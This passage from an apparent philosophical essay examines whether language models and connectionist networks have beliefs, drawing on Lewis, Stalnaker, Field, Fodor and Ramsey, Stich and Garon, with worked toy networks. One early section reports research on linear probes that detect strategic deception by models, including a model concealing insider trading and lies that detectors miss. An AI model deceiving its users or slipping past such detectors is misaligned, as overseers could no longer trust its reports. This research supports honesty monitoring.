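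Accuracy below chance needs explaining, since a probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, found that models use two directions. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let s be 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. Apart from what the statement is about, the activations are roughly

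t·G + t·s·P

where G and P are vectors. A probe that has seen only ordinary statements has no reason to separate G from P, because s is always 1, so it may learn their sum. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 1.5, this probe gives 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 for a true ordinary statement. For a true negated statement it gives 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, and therefore calls it false. If both lengths were 1, it would give zero for every negated statement and could only guess.

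Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe find G alone. Bürger and colleagues' probe detected simple lies with 94% accuracy. Williams and colleagues describe a similar response by Marks and Tegmark, who designed new datasets to address Levinstein and Herrmann's objections and used interventions to check that the directions they found affected the models' outputs. So the failure with negation looks like a fault in particular probes rather than proof that models lack anything like a representation of truth.

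Newer probes are designed to detect deception directly. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them in more realistic situations, including one where the model conceals insider trading. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but they still considered this too unreliable for a robust defence. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors on more than 70,000 responses and found that they consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone.

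A probe can be good at detecting deception without detecting beliefs. Williams and colleagues explain that, on the usual definitions, lying is asserting something you don't believe, and deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief. Someone can say false things in jokes, fiction and role play without doing either. A probe that detects an instruction to be dishonest, or a tendency that often accompanies dishonesty, could pass most tests of deception probes without separating what the model believes from what it intends.

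### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set out what else a representation needs before we should treat it as a belief. They propose four standards:

- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed, what it represents as true should mostly be true.
- Coherence: what it represents as true should fit together logically, for example across negations and rephrasings.
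- Uniformity: it should represent truth in the same way across different subjects and kinds of statement.
- Use: the representation should guide what the model does in a way that suits its content.

Each standard excludes some of the candidates that satisfied Burns and colleagues' loss. Random words fail the accuracy standard, and so do Alice's opinions if she is often wrong. The probe that learned G + P fails the uniformity standard. The use standard, which resembles Harding's second criterion, excludes information that the model never uses. According to Williams and colleagues, Herrmann and Levinstein treat meeting these standards as a matter of degree, so a representation can be more or less like a belief.

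Checking for coherence requires looking at many representations at once. Suppose a probe gives "Greg lives in Rome" a probability of 0.8 and "Greg lives in Italy" a probability of 0.5. These probabilities conflict because Rome is in Italy, so the first sentence can't be more probable than the second. Examining the activations for only one of the sentences could not reveal the problem. To find out whether a direction carries beliefs, we have to assign contents to a large set of states together and check whether they make sense as one view of the world. This is how a top-down interpreter works, even though the states here are activations inside a network.

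Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where the model should know the truth, because requiring it everywhere would rule out false beliefs. This requirement also has a precedent in Lewis's principle of charity, which attributes to Karl the beliefs that his evidence supports.

A bottom-up theorist can reply that these standards are only evidence of belief. Some mechanism makes a state a belief, on this view, and coherence is a sign that we have found it, just as a regular pulse is a sign of a working heart. The reply is consistent, but it needs an independent account of the mechanism, and no method discussed so far supplies one. Without that account, we can't identify a state as a belief without relying on how it fits with the others. This is in line with Lewis's view that being somewhat rational is part of having beliefs.

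The standard of use also involves goals. Suppose we change a model's activations so that it represents Greg as living in Peru instead of Italy, and then ask where he lives. The model should now say "Peru" if it aims to inform us, but avoid that answer if it aims to mislead us. So we have to assume something about the model's goals to judge whether the change had the effect that a change of belief should have. Much like someone watching Ann and Ben take their umbrellas, the investigator has to work out the beliefs and goals together.

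## Belief states that have no sentence-like parts

Researchers who probe for propositions or edit single facts treat each belief as a separate item that they can find or change. People ordinarily think of beliefs this way too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of this picture, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and adds one new belief to those already in Kai's mind. Lewis thought that this picture might be wrong, and that our ordinary understanding of belief doesn't depend on it. If he was right, a network could have beliefs even if no part of it carries any single belief.

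### Tearing up a map

Lewis's argument builds on a contrast between sentences and maps. We may be able to tear from a page of sentences a piece that contains only the fact that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but we can't do this with a map. Smaller pieces of the map don't help, because there is no clear point at which a piece is just big enough to represent something and too small to divide further.

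Lewis then applied this to the mind. A representation is like language to the extent that parts of its content are the contents of its parts. If our beliefs are a map by which we steer, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey put it, they are not like language. In that case, nothing in Kai's head is just the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, so that belief, on its own, can't be what makes Kai turn east.

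Lewis concluded that if the mind works like a map, "beliefs" is a bogus plural: "You have beliefs the way you have the blues". We can't tell from grammar whether a plural is bogus. Suppose each firing of a certain neuron makes you shiver for four seconds, and during a long bout it fires every two seconds. The shivers would overlap, but we could still count them, so "shivers" would be a genuine plural. If shivering works some other way, there may be no individual shivers to count.

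Lewis allowed that we could still use "one belief" for the condition of having some mental map or other that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy. But countless different maps meet that condition, and he denied that such a mixed condition causes anything. He made the same point about a piece of meat fried in Footscray. The meat has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, but it would be absurd to list this property as a further cause of its being cooked. When we say that Kai turned east because of a belief about Collingwood, we should mean that Kai's whole system of beliefs caused the turn, a system according to which, among other things, Collingwood is east of Fitzroy.

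Lewis thinks holograms and connectionist networks (networks of simple connected units, such as today's neural networks) are even less like a page of sentences. Each piece of a broken hologram of the map shows a blurred version of the whole layout, whereas a piece of the paper map shows only one area. Something similar happens when two neurons store cats, cars and bridges along directions 120 degrees apart. Silencing the second neuron leaves cats unchanged and makes cars and bridges indistinguishable, because both become (−0.5, 0), rather than deleting one of the three.

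### Angus's journey

Stalnaker agrees that beliefs might be like a map but rejects the claim about the plural "beliefs". He takes the word to refer to the many propositions a person believes, even if a single mental map determines them all.

He seems right about the word, but this doesn't address Lewis's point about causes. A person can believe a thousand propositions without having a separate inner cause of behaviour for each, just as we can answer a thousand questions about a wedding from one photograph.

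Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, gives the example of Angus, who believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. When Angus wants to travel from Edinburgh to either city and cares only about keeping the journey short, he goes to Liverpool. If someone asks him whether Liverpool is closer, he says yes without hesitating. Even if he answers by consulting a mental map, or stores the information in an inner code whose grammar is nothing like English, it would be absurd to say that he doesn't have the belief.

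Stalnaker accepts that scientists may discover sentences of an inner language in our heads, but he claims that we don't commit ourselves to there being any when we say what someone believes.

### Three kinds of holism

Critics sometimes reject the idea of map-like belief because they think it leads to holism, on which the content of one state depends on many others. Stalnaker separates three doctrines that go by this name:

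- Holism about form: the representation has no separate part for each proposition it represents.
- Holism about explanation: we have to explain what the whole represents first, and what its parts represent by their role in the whole.
- Holism about meaning: any small change in the representation changes a large share of the propositions it represents.

A map has the first kind of holism without the last. Suppose a map shows ten suburbs in a row from west to east, and so shows which suburb is further east in each of the 45 pairs. If we swap the neighbours Fitzroy and Collingwood, only one of those 45 facts changes.

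Each sentence on a page may express one proposition, but if the meaning of every word depends on the whole page, changing one sentence changes what all the others mean.

Stalnaker thinks only holism about meaning is harmful. Holism about form is a hypothesis about how a particular mind works, and ordinary talk of beliefs doesn't assume that it is true or false. He accepts holism about explanation, which is part of the top-down approach, and would expect to need it even if we did have sentences in our heads.

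Holism about meaning would make it hard to change one's mind. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example of someone who accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. Rejecting the sentence changes what the person would infer from it. If all these inferences help fix its meaning, the person has not rejected what they once accepted. Two people could never quite disagree either, because each would mean something different by the same sentence.

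Holists have several replies. One is to compare meanings by similarity instead of asking whether they are the same, although Block concedes that nobody has said how to measure this similarity. Another comes from Lewis, who held that a state can fit a role well enough without fitting it perfectly. For example, three inferences might be closely linked to the word "if", and we could require someone who uses the word to accept any two of them. People could then disagree about the third and still mean the same thing.

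Fodor and Lepore also objected that holism would rule out psychological laws, such as the law that believing one is in immediate danger releases adrenalin. If no two people share exactly that belief, the law applies to nobody. Block answers that a law can be about beliefs in general, for example that anyone who has a goal and believes an action is necessary for it will try to perform that action. This can be true even if no two people ever have the same goal. Block compares holistic mental states to the complete contents of a computer's memory and disk, which rarely recur but still change according to exact laws. The complete activations of a large network also rarely recur and still change according to exact laws.

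According to Stalnaker, Lewis's account of how words refer commits him to holism about meaning, but his method of interpreting people by their rationality does not. On that account of reference, "Aristotle" refers to whoever best fits everything the speaker's total theory says about him. Learning one new fact about Aristotle therefore changes the content of every belief the speaker would express with his name. A top-down theorist can avoid this result by using Lewis's method for interpreting Karl without his account of words.

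### Field's demand for structure

The philosopher Hartry Field argued that a mind needs more internal structure than this. Someone who thinks that people are purely physical has to explain how a physical thing can be related to propositions, which are abstract, and can't do so one proposition at a time because there are endlessly many that a person might believe. In the 1970s, Field split the problem in two, much as Strawman does, with one account of how people store inner sentences and another of what the sentences mean. Because the sentences share a limited vocabulary, the second account can cover endlessly many propositions.

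Stalnaker offers another general rule. A state carries the information that it is raining if rain causes the state and the thinker would not have been in it without rain. The state represents rain if it would carry this information under normal conditions. It is a belief only if the information is also available to guide what the thinker does. The rule applies to any proposition and does not refer to parts of the state. The height of a column of mercury is likewise related to countless temperatures without containing a symbol for any of them.

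Field replied that this does not explain why states and contents match up so systematically. The mercury tracks only one quantity, while a believer must track many things that vary independently. Field concluded that the states must have a fine-grained structure of their own.

We can test this argument on an imaginary machine that tracks only whether it is raining and whether a shop is open. It has one light for each of the four possible combinations, and a light goes dark when the machine rules out that combination.

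| What the machine believes | Rain, shop open | Rain, shop closed | Dry, shop open | Dry, shop closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | lit | lit | dark | dark |
| It is not raining | dark | dark | lit | lit |
| It is raining or the shop is open | lit | lit | lit | dark |
| If it is raining, the shop is open | lit | dark | lit | lit |

The machine has 15 consistent belief states, one for each way of leaving at least one light on. With ten questions it would need 1,024 lights, and the number of belief states would be about 10^308. Nobody could link each of those states to the world separately, so Field was right that the states need some structure. The lights provide that structure, but no single light represents the belief that it is raining. That belief consists in both dry-weather lights being off, and the same two lights help to determine the machine's other beliefs. Field's argument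 therefore shows that belief states must be systematic, but it doesn't show that each belief has its own part.

However, inner sentences have the practical advantage of being far more compact. Each new question doubles the number of lights, so 30 questions need more than a billion lights, while 30 short sentences could record the answers. A finite brain or network would therefore benefit from something more compact than a separate light for every possibility.

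### Reusable parts

Jerry Fodor added an argument from systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that Kai admires Greg can also think that Greg admires Kai. If thoughts are inner sentences, this is easy to explain, because the two thoughts use the same words in a different order. If each thought were an unrelated state, this would be a strange coincidence.

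But maps are systematic too. If a map can show Collingwood east of Fitzroy, we can make one that shows the reverse by swapping the labels. This requires reusable parts that stand for Fitzroy and Collingwood, but not a part that stands for the whole proposition. So a bottom-up investigator might be able to find a network's concepts but not its separate beliefs.

Language models do have reusable parts of this kind. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags linking names to countries, a model that had placed Alice in Paris placed her in Bangkok instead. This is some evidence that the model combines parts the way a sentence does, but only for short lists of facts in text it had just read.

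Fodor also thought that inner sentences explained how beliefs cause things. If Kai wants to be warm, and believes that lighting the stove will make the room warm, Kai will probably come to want to light the stove. The belief and the desire seem to need a shared part, the thought of being warm, in order to interact. However, a machine with lights could choose its actions by checking which ones lead to warmth in every possibility still lit. It would follow the same principle without storing a conditional sentence. The principle describes how the contents of beliefs and desires are related, so we can't infer from it alone what mechanism connects them.

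In *Lewis's Strawman*, Margolis and Laurence (2002) doubt that map-like states can represent everything people believe. It is hard to see what feature of a map would correspond to the belief that sugar would dissolve if you put it in this coffee, or to Sam's belief that Cathy said that Dave hoped she would win. The lights can represent "not", "or" and a simple "if" without sentences, but Sam's belief is harder to represent this way. Inner sentences show well how his belief is related to what Cathy said and what Dave hoped, but lights added for whether Sam has that belief would not show this.

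Margolis and Laurence also dispute Lewis's claim that we can't defend inner sentences as a scientific hypothesis and still rely on our ordinary understanding of belief. They agree with him that this understanding is neutral about inner sentences. But they argue that scientists could discover that inner sentences play the role we associate with beliefs, just as Lewis expected them to discover that neural states do. This seems right, and it means that whether inner sentences play this role could differ between people and networks, or between one network and another.

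### Believing everything that follows

Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be if the belief were true. The machine works the same way, but with only four possibilities. Let B be the set of possibilities that a thinker has not ruled out. The thinker believes P if P is true in every possibility in B (B ⊆ P). If P implies Q, then P ⊆ Q, so B ⊆ Q. A thinker who believes P therefore also believes everything that follows from P.

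This is harmless when the machine believes that it is raining and therefore that it is raining or the shop is open, but it is a more serious problem in mathematics. Seventeen is necessarily prime, and the angles of a Euclidean triangle necessarily add up to 180 degrees. Both claims are true in every possible world, so on this view they have the same content and everyone believes both. But someone could know that seventeen is prime without ever having heard the fact about triangles.

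The encyclopedia article *Propositional Attitudes* describes two replies that Stalnaker made in 1984. One is that when we say what someone believes, we sometimes report a different proposition from the one our words express. Stalnaker illustrates this with O'Leary, who doesn't believe that a fortnight is fourteen days. O'Leary lacks information about the word "fortnight".

Stalnaker thinks something similar is true of mathematics. He imagines English speakers who count in base eight, so their "ten" means eight and their "hundred" means sixty-four. A child there says that twenty-six times one hundred is twenty-six hundred. In our terms, this means that 22 × 64 = 1,408. Yet it would be misleading to say that the child believes this, since we need to calculate the answer and the child only has to know how the numerals work. The belief seems to be partly about the numerals.

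Field argued that this reply can't remove the need for finer structure in mental states. One difficulty is that people may know what all the words mean. Suppose Kai knows what "seventeen" and "prime" mean and how to combine them into a sentence. These facts imply that "seventeen is prime" is true. If Kai believes everything that follows from Kai's beliefs, then Kai must believe that this sentence is true, and the same holds for every other mathematical truth that Kai has the words for.

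Stalnaker's other reply is that people don't always put their beliefs together. Someone might have one mental map with Collingwood east of Fitzroy and another with Fitzroy east of Carlton, and never realise that Collingwood is east of Carlton. They would be unlikely to miss this if all three suburbs were on the same map. The reply could also apply to the language model that advised people to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower but didn't name the tower when asked about towers in Rome. The model may draw on different bodies of information for the two questions.

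This gives the belief state parts again, though each part contains many beliefs. We also need some independent way to decide how many parts there are, or we could explain away any mistake by adding another. A theory with a few large parts still attributes too many consequences to people as beliefs, and one with many small parts leaves out conclusions that they obviously draw. Robbins argues in *To structure, or not to structure?* (2004) that every theory of this kind attributes too many beliefs, too few, or both. Replacing possible worlds with some other kind of circumstance doesn't seem to help. According to *Propositional Attitudes*, Scott Soames showed in 1987 that versions of the same problems return.

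Possible worlds are therefore useful for describing what a belief rules out, but they are a poor guide to which of its consequences a thinker has worked out. To determine that, we need to know something about how the thinker stores and uses information.

### The queen and the beer

Dennett tells of a programmer who criticised a rival's chess program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. Opponents could use the remark to predict how the program would play, but no line of the program represented this aim. The early queen moves resulted from many other things the program did when choosing a move.

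Fodor could accept this example. He allowed that a system may have standing tendencies that it doesn't represent, much as a calculator follows the rules of addition without containing a statement of them. He required an explicit representation only when a particular thought causes something.

Two chess programs that both bring their queens out early can show what difference an explicit representation would make. One has a rule that awards points for doing so. The other awards points for having many possible moves, and the queen usually provides the most. If we change the game so that the queen can move only one square, the first program will still bring it out early, but the second probably won't. A top-down theorist can use this result to say that the first program wants its queen out early and the second wants freedom to move. The theorist doesn't have to look inside either program, but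 does have to consider how they would play games that nobody may ever set up.

Even when a particular thought does seem to cause an action, we may not be able to say which thought it was. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia getting up from the couch for a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, that there are at least three bottles, that they are a certain cheap brand, and so on. If these descriptions vary in nine independent ways, with ten options for each, she has a billion beliefs about the beer. If each is a separate stored item, there must be a fact about exactly which of them made her stand up. But if someone says she got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, Schwitzgebel thinks it would be absurd to reply that the real cause was her belief about the fridge door.

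He calls this the problem of causal specification. One solution is that Cynthia has a single detailed representation of the fridge that contains all these beliefs. But a detailed representation can imply things she doesn't believe. If it contains a triangle, it implies that the angles add up to 180 degrees, which she may never have learned. If it contains a hidden contradiction, everything follows from it by the usual laws of logic. She also can't attend to all of it at once, so we would still have to ask which part she used.

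Schwitzgebel himself thinks that believing something is having a certain pattern of dispositions, such as being disposed to go to the fridge when one wants a beer. Many descriptions can fit the same pattern, just as we can describe a complicated shape in more or less detail, and there need not be a single correct one.

The problem is a good objection to treating every belief as a separate stored item, but some descriptions of the cause are still better than others. If Cynthia would have got up for any brand of beer, the brand made no difference. If she would have stayed on the couch had the beer been in the garage, it mattered that the beer was in the fridge. A top-down theorist can use these facts about what she would have done. In a network, researchers can also test what made a difference by changing the activations. But if the network stores its facts in the same weights, like the small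 network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon used to argue against separate beliefs, there may be no way to change one fact without changing others.

### Looking up "p or q"

Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests that a thought log should record only the active attitudes or the most important ones. One objection from mechanistic interpretability is that even a shortened log would not distinguish a system that looks up "p or q" from one that looks up p and then infers "p or q". The two systems can behave differently in other situations.

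Suppose two networks help someone find a key. Both store "The key is in the drawer". The second also stores "The key is in the drawer or the coat", which the first would have to derive. We then tell both that the drawer is empty, and each deletes "The key is in the drawer" but keeps any other entries.

| Question | Network that derives "drawer or coat" | Network that also stores it |
|---|---|---|
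| Before the news: is the key in the drawer? | Yes | Yes |
| Before the news: is it in the drawer or the coat? | Yes | Yes |
| After the news: is it in the drawer or the coat? | Doesn't know | Yes |
| After the news: where should we look? | Doesn't know | In the coat |

If we list only what each network believed before the news, the lists are identical, and we can't predict that one network will send us to the coat. But an interpreter in Lewis's tradition can use more than a list of yes-or-no beliefs. An interpretation has to fit how the network would respond to new evidence, and Lewis's suggested format for recording attitudes includes degrees of belief.

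Suppose both networks have a credence of 0.9 that the key is in the drawer. The first has a credence of 0.01 that it is in the coat, and the second 0.09. Their credences in "drawer or coat" are therefore 0.91 and 0.99. When they learn that the drawer is empty, each divides its credence in the coat by 0.1, its earlier credence that the key was not in the drawer. The first gets 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and the second gets 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. So a small difference in their earlier credences explains why only the second outputs advice to try the coat.

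Chalmers also describes additions to thought logging that would help. Reason logging would record which attitudes support which others, so the first network's log would show that "drawer or coat" depended on its belief about the drawer. Mechanism logging would record the internal process behind each attitude. Both go beyond listing beliefs, but a top-down theorist can accept them.

The objection is harder to answer if the two networks have the same credences and would respond to all evidence in the same way. One may still look up an answer that the other has to work out. Perhaps the second makes mistakes when a question lists more than five places, or when damage affects the circuits it uses for logic. A top-down theorist could say that this network doesn't believe the longer statements, because it can't use them. This amounts to setting a limit on how much work a system may do to reach something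 it already believes.

Such a limit would also avoid the implication that people believe every truth of mathematics. Suppose the limit is five steps, and a network that stores only p needs three steps to get from p to q and three more to get from q to r. It believes p and q but not r, even though r follows. But any particular limit seems arbitrary. Someone in a hurry can use less of what they know than someone with an hour to think, so to say what a system believes, we may first have to say how much time and effort we are allowing it.

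A top-down theorist doesn't have to count every difference in processing as a difference in belief. Two children may both know that seven eights are fifty-six, one by heart and the other by adding eights. To predict which of them will manage seventeen eights, a teacher has to find out how each gets the answer. Chalmers likewise accepts that an explanation of an AI system's algorithm will often predict more than an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals.

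## Networks that store many facts in the same weights

A map has no separate part for each belief, but it does show each suburb in a separate place. A network might lack even that separation if every weight helps to store every fact it has learned. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network that they took to store facts this way. They argued that if human memory works the same way, nobody has any beliefs. The conclusion that nobody has beliefs is called eliminativism about belief.

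### Sixteen propositions

Their first network, Network A, judged whether sixteen propositions about animals were true. It had 16 inputs, four hidden units (neurons between the inputs and the output) and one output. Eight inputs encoded the animal and eight encoded the feature attributed to it. Here are four of the sixteen propositions, along with one that only a second network learned:

| Proposition | Code for the animal | Code for the feature | Target |
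|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | True |
| Dogs have fleas | 11000011 | 00111111 | True |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | True |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 | False |
| Fish have eggs (second network only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

Training adjusted 68 weights and five biases until the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The network also classified two new propositions correctly, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

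No part of Network A stores only the fact that dogs have paws. Many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences could be identified as the new fact.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because some of the differences between A and B may have nothing to do with fish eggs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks that start from different random weights often learn a task equally well but end up with very different weights, even though they divide up the space of hidden activity similarly. Two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions might therefore differ throughout.

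### From shared weights to no beliefs

The argument starts from the claim that people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states that have contents and cause other attitudes and behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues call this propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler says he stayed at the village hotel and came back by train, but Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

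Many older models of memory fit this picture because they give each proposition its own node in a diagram, so we can delete one proposition or ask whether a search reached it. Ramsey and colleagues think such questions make no sense for Network A. They also point out that psychologists treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group about which we can generalise. But the networks that store this fact seem to have nothing in common that we could describe in terms of weights and units.

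It doesn't follow immediately that beliefs don't exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but there are planets. But chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, didn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues accept that no general rule separates the two kinds of case. We have to judge whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to what the old theory described. They think Network A contains nothing similar enough to a belief.

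They argue only that if networks like this are the right account of human memory, and not just of how the brain carries out some more orderly process, then there are no beliefs. Someone who is certain that beliefs exist can use the same argument to reject the networks as an account of memory.

Ramsey and colleagues considered three places where the missing beliefs might be:

- The hidden activations: each proposition produces its own pattern in the four hidden units. But the pattern disappears when the network moves on to another input, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials.
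- The network's dispositions to produce those patterns: these do last, but Ramsey and colleagues argue that we can't separate one disposition from another, or say that one was active while another was idle.
- A hidden code: perhaps the weights store each proposition separately in a way that nobody has noticed. They had no argument against this and conceded that such a discovery would seriously undermine their case.

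The reply about activations is less convincing for language models. A language model keeps activations for every word of a conversation, so it can hold many facts at once for as long as the conversation lasts. If we tell it that Henry's keys are in the refrigerator, it can use this without retraining. But it must keep its knowledge of kangaroos somewhere else between conversations, which is why Chalmers places dispositional attitudes in the weights.

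### Three facts in four weights

We can look for a hidden code in a network small enough to work through by hand. It has four inputs, no hidden units and one output, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. It has to learn the right output for three patterns, +1 for true and −1 for false:

- Pattern 1: (1, 1, 1, 1), true
- Pattern 2: (1, 1, −1, −1), true
- Pattern 3: (1, −1, 1, −1), false

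The patterns are perpendicular to one another. To find weights that work, we multiply each pattern by its target, add up the results and divide by four:

w = [(1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, 1, −1, −1) − (1, −1, 1, −1)] / 4 = (1, 3, −1, 1) / 4

Every weight contributes to every answer, as in Network A. Deleting a weight changes all three outputs, but subtracting (1, 1, 1, 1)/4 from the weights removes only the first fact.

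| Weights | Output for pattern 1 | Output for pattern 2 | Output for pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 3, −1, 1)/4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second weight deleted: (1, 0, −1, 1)/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| First fact subtracted: (0, 2, −2, 0)/4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Adding a fact works the same way. If the network also learns that (1, −1, −1, 1) is true, its weights become (2, 2, −2, 2)/4. This changes all four weights, by the new pattern divided by four. Each fact therefore has its own direction in weight space (the space with one dimension per weight), even though no weight belongs to a single fact.

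### Overlapping patterns

This works neatly because the patterns are perpendicular. Suppose instead that a network accepts both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), which share three of their four numbers. Subtracting (1, 1, 1, 1)/4 lowers the first output by 1 and the second by 0.5. Subtracting (1, 1, 1, 3)/6 instead avoids this side effect, lowering the first output by 1 and leaving the second unchanged. But we can't work out this direction from the first fact alone, because it depends on which other facts we want to keep.

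Overlap can also cause a network to overwrite what it already knows when it learns something new without practising the old material, which researchers call catastrophic interference. The codes for "Dogs have paws" and "Dogs have fleas" share 14 of their 16 digits, so training on one alone is likely to affect the other.

When there are more patterns than weights, even a careful change can't isolate every fact. Take the network that has learned four patterns and show it a fifth, (1, 1, −1, 1). It outputs 2, so it counts the fifth pattern as true without any training on it. This is because the fifth pattern is a combination of the others, and its output always satisfies

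output 5 = (output 1 + output 2 − output 3 + output 4) / 2

Fixing any four of these outputs also fixes the remaining one. We could still turn the first answer from true to false without reversing the others, but at least one of them would have to become stronger or weaker. The overlap that lets the network generalise also prevents us from changing one answer without affecting any of the others.

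We can't simply divide Network A's weights into one component for each fact, because its hidden units combine the animal with the feature. The network needs these units because without them, its output would depend on a score for the animal plus a score for the feature. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have fins" are true, while "Dogs have fins" and "Fish have legs" are false. Both pairs contain the same animals and features, so their total scores would be equal, and no weights could make both true propositions come out positive and both false ones negative.

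We can still calculate, for each proposition, how much a slight change in each of the 73 weights and biases would affect the output. This gives sixteen lists of 73 numbers. Unless a proposition's list is a combination of the other fifteen, some small change will alter the answer to that proposition and leave the other answers almost unchanged. To turn a true answer into a false one, we would have to take many small steps and recalculate the lists after each.

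This is not quite the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues worried about. One answer can usually be changed on its own even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so being able to do this doesn't show that a network was already storing a separate item.

### What Clouseau relied on

Ramsey and colleagues relied on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's description of connectionist networks. Smolensky replied that we can identify beliefs with components of the weights if we define the components by their meaning, not by which connections they involve. In the network with three facts, the component for the first fact is (1, 1, 1, 1)/4. It has content, and we can add or remove it separately.

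This also helps answer the objection that networks storing the same fact have nothing in common. A network with four weights accepts (1, 1, 1, 1) whenever its weights add up to more than zero, whatever else it has learned. This is a single, simple condition, but the condition for a network with hidden units is much more complicated and may not pick out a group useful to psychologists.

*Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) challenges the claim about causes with a counterexample. Ramsey and colleagues had assumed that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, everything else they encode must be active too. The small network shows how this assumption can fail. All four weights help produce the answer to the second pattern, but removing the first fact doesn't change that answer, so the first fact is inactive even though the weights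 that store it are active.

We can even answer a question like the one about Clouseau. Give the network the input (1, 1, 0, 0), which is halfway between the first two patterns. The output is 1, and we can divide it up:

- The first fact contributes 0.5.
- The second fact contributes 0.5.
- The third fact contributes 0.

So there is a definite answer to which facts the network used, even though its weights are as mixed as they could be. Facts that we can separate in this way might not count as truly distributed if "distributed" also means that no direction in weight space is separable. But then we would need evidence beyond a list of its weights to show that Network A is distributed.

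The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a simpler test, asking what would have happened without the belief. I wouldn't have called the emergency services if I hadn't believed there had been a car crash, but I would have called them even if I hadn't believed that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that this test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, in which case Clark's test wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause.

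Measuring contributions avoids part of this problem. If any output above 0.4 counts as "true", the small network's output for (1, 1, 0, 0) will still be "true" after we remove either of the first two facts. By Clark's test, neither fact was a cause, but each contributed half of the output. The small network can't model a belief that has an effect only when another is missing, because a fact's contribution never depends on the other facts. A network with hidden units could model such a belief, so researchers would have to measure what each component did on a given occasion, as well as what happens when they remove it.

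But Smolensky's components may not be enough for someone who wants a belief to explain an answer. Any set of four weights, even a random one, is a sum of four perpendicular patterns, each multiplied by a quarter of the network's output for that pattern. So saying that the weights contain a lot of the first pattern is just another way of saying that the network would answer "true" to it. The components are dispositions after all, although Ramsey and colleagues were wrong to think that dispositions in such a network could never be separate.

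### Gliders

Dennett's reply doesn't require any separable components. *Real Patterns* (1991) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. Some groups of five live cells, called gliders, change shape and then return to their original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. A glider soon leaves behind all the cells it started with, so it can't be identified with any particular cells, but it is still easy to track and predict.

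Dennett counts a pattern as real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. Listing the state of every cell in a 100-by-100 grid in the Game of Life takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only a glider, we can give its position, direction and which of its four shapes it has in about 17 bits, and predict what comes next. Someone could build a chess computer out of such cells, and we could predict its moves by taking the intentional stance, without following any individual cell.

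If beliefs are patterns of this kind, a network can have them even if it stores many facts in the same weights. As Stich points out, on a view like Dennett's nothing we discover about mechanisms could show that creatures lack beliefs, provided they behave in the right way. But it is doubtful that Network A does. We can predict its answers by saying that it believes dogs have fur, but all it does with this belief is output a number when given one particular input. It has no goals, and it can't combine the belief with another to reach a conclusion. An interpretationist could reasonably deny that it has beliefs because it does so little, regardless of how it stores what it has learned.

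Other philosophers also reject the premise about ordinary thinking. Bogdan denies that commonsense psychology is committed to any particular design of the mind, because he sees it as a practice of sharing information about one another rather than an early scientific theory. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares the networks with quantum physics, which may not support our ordinary picture of tables and chairs but doesn't imply that there are none. Lewis's argument about maps leads to a similar conclusion.

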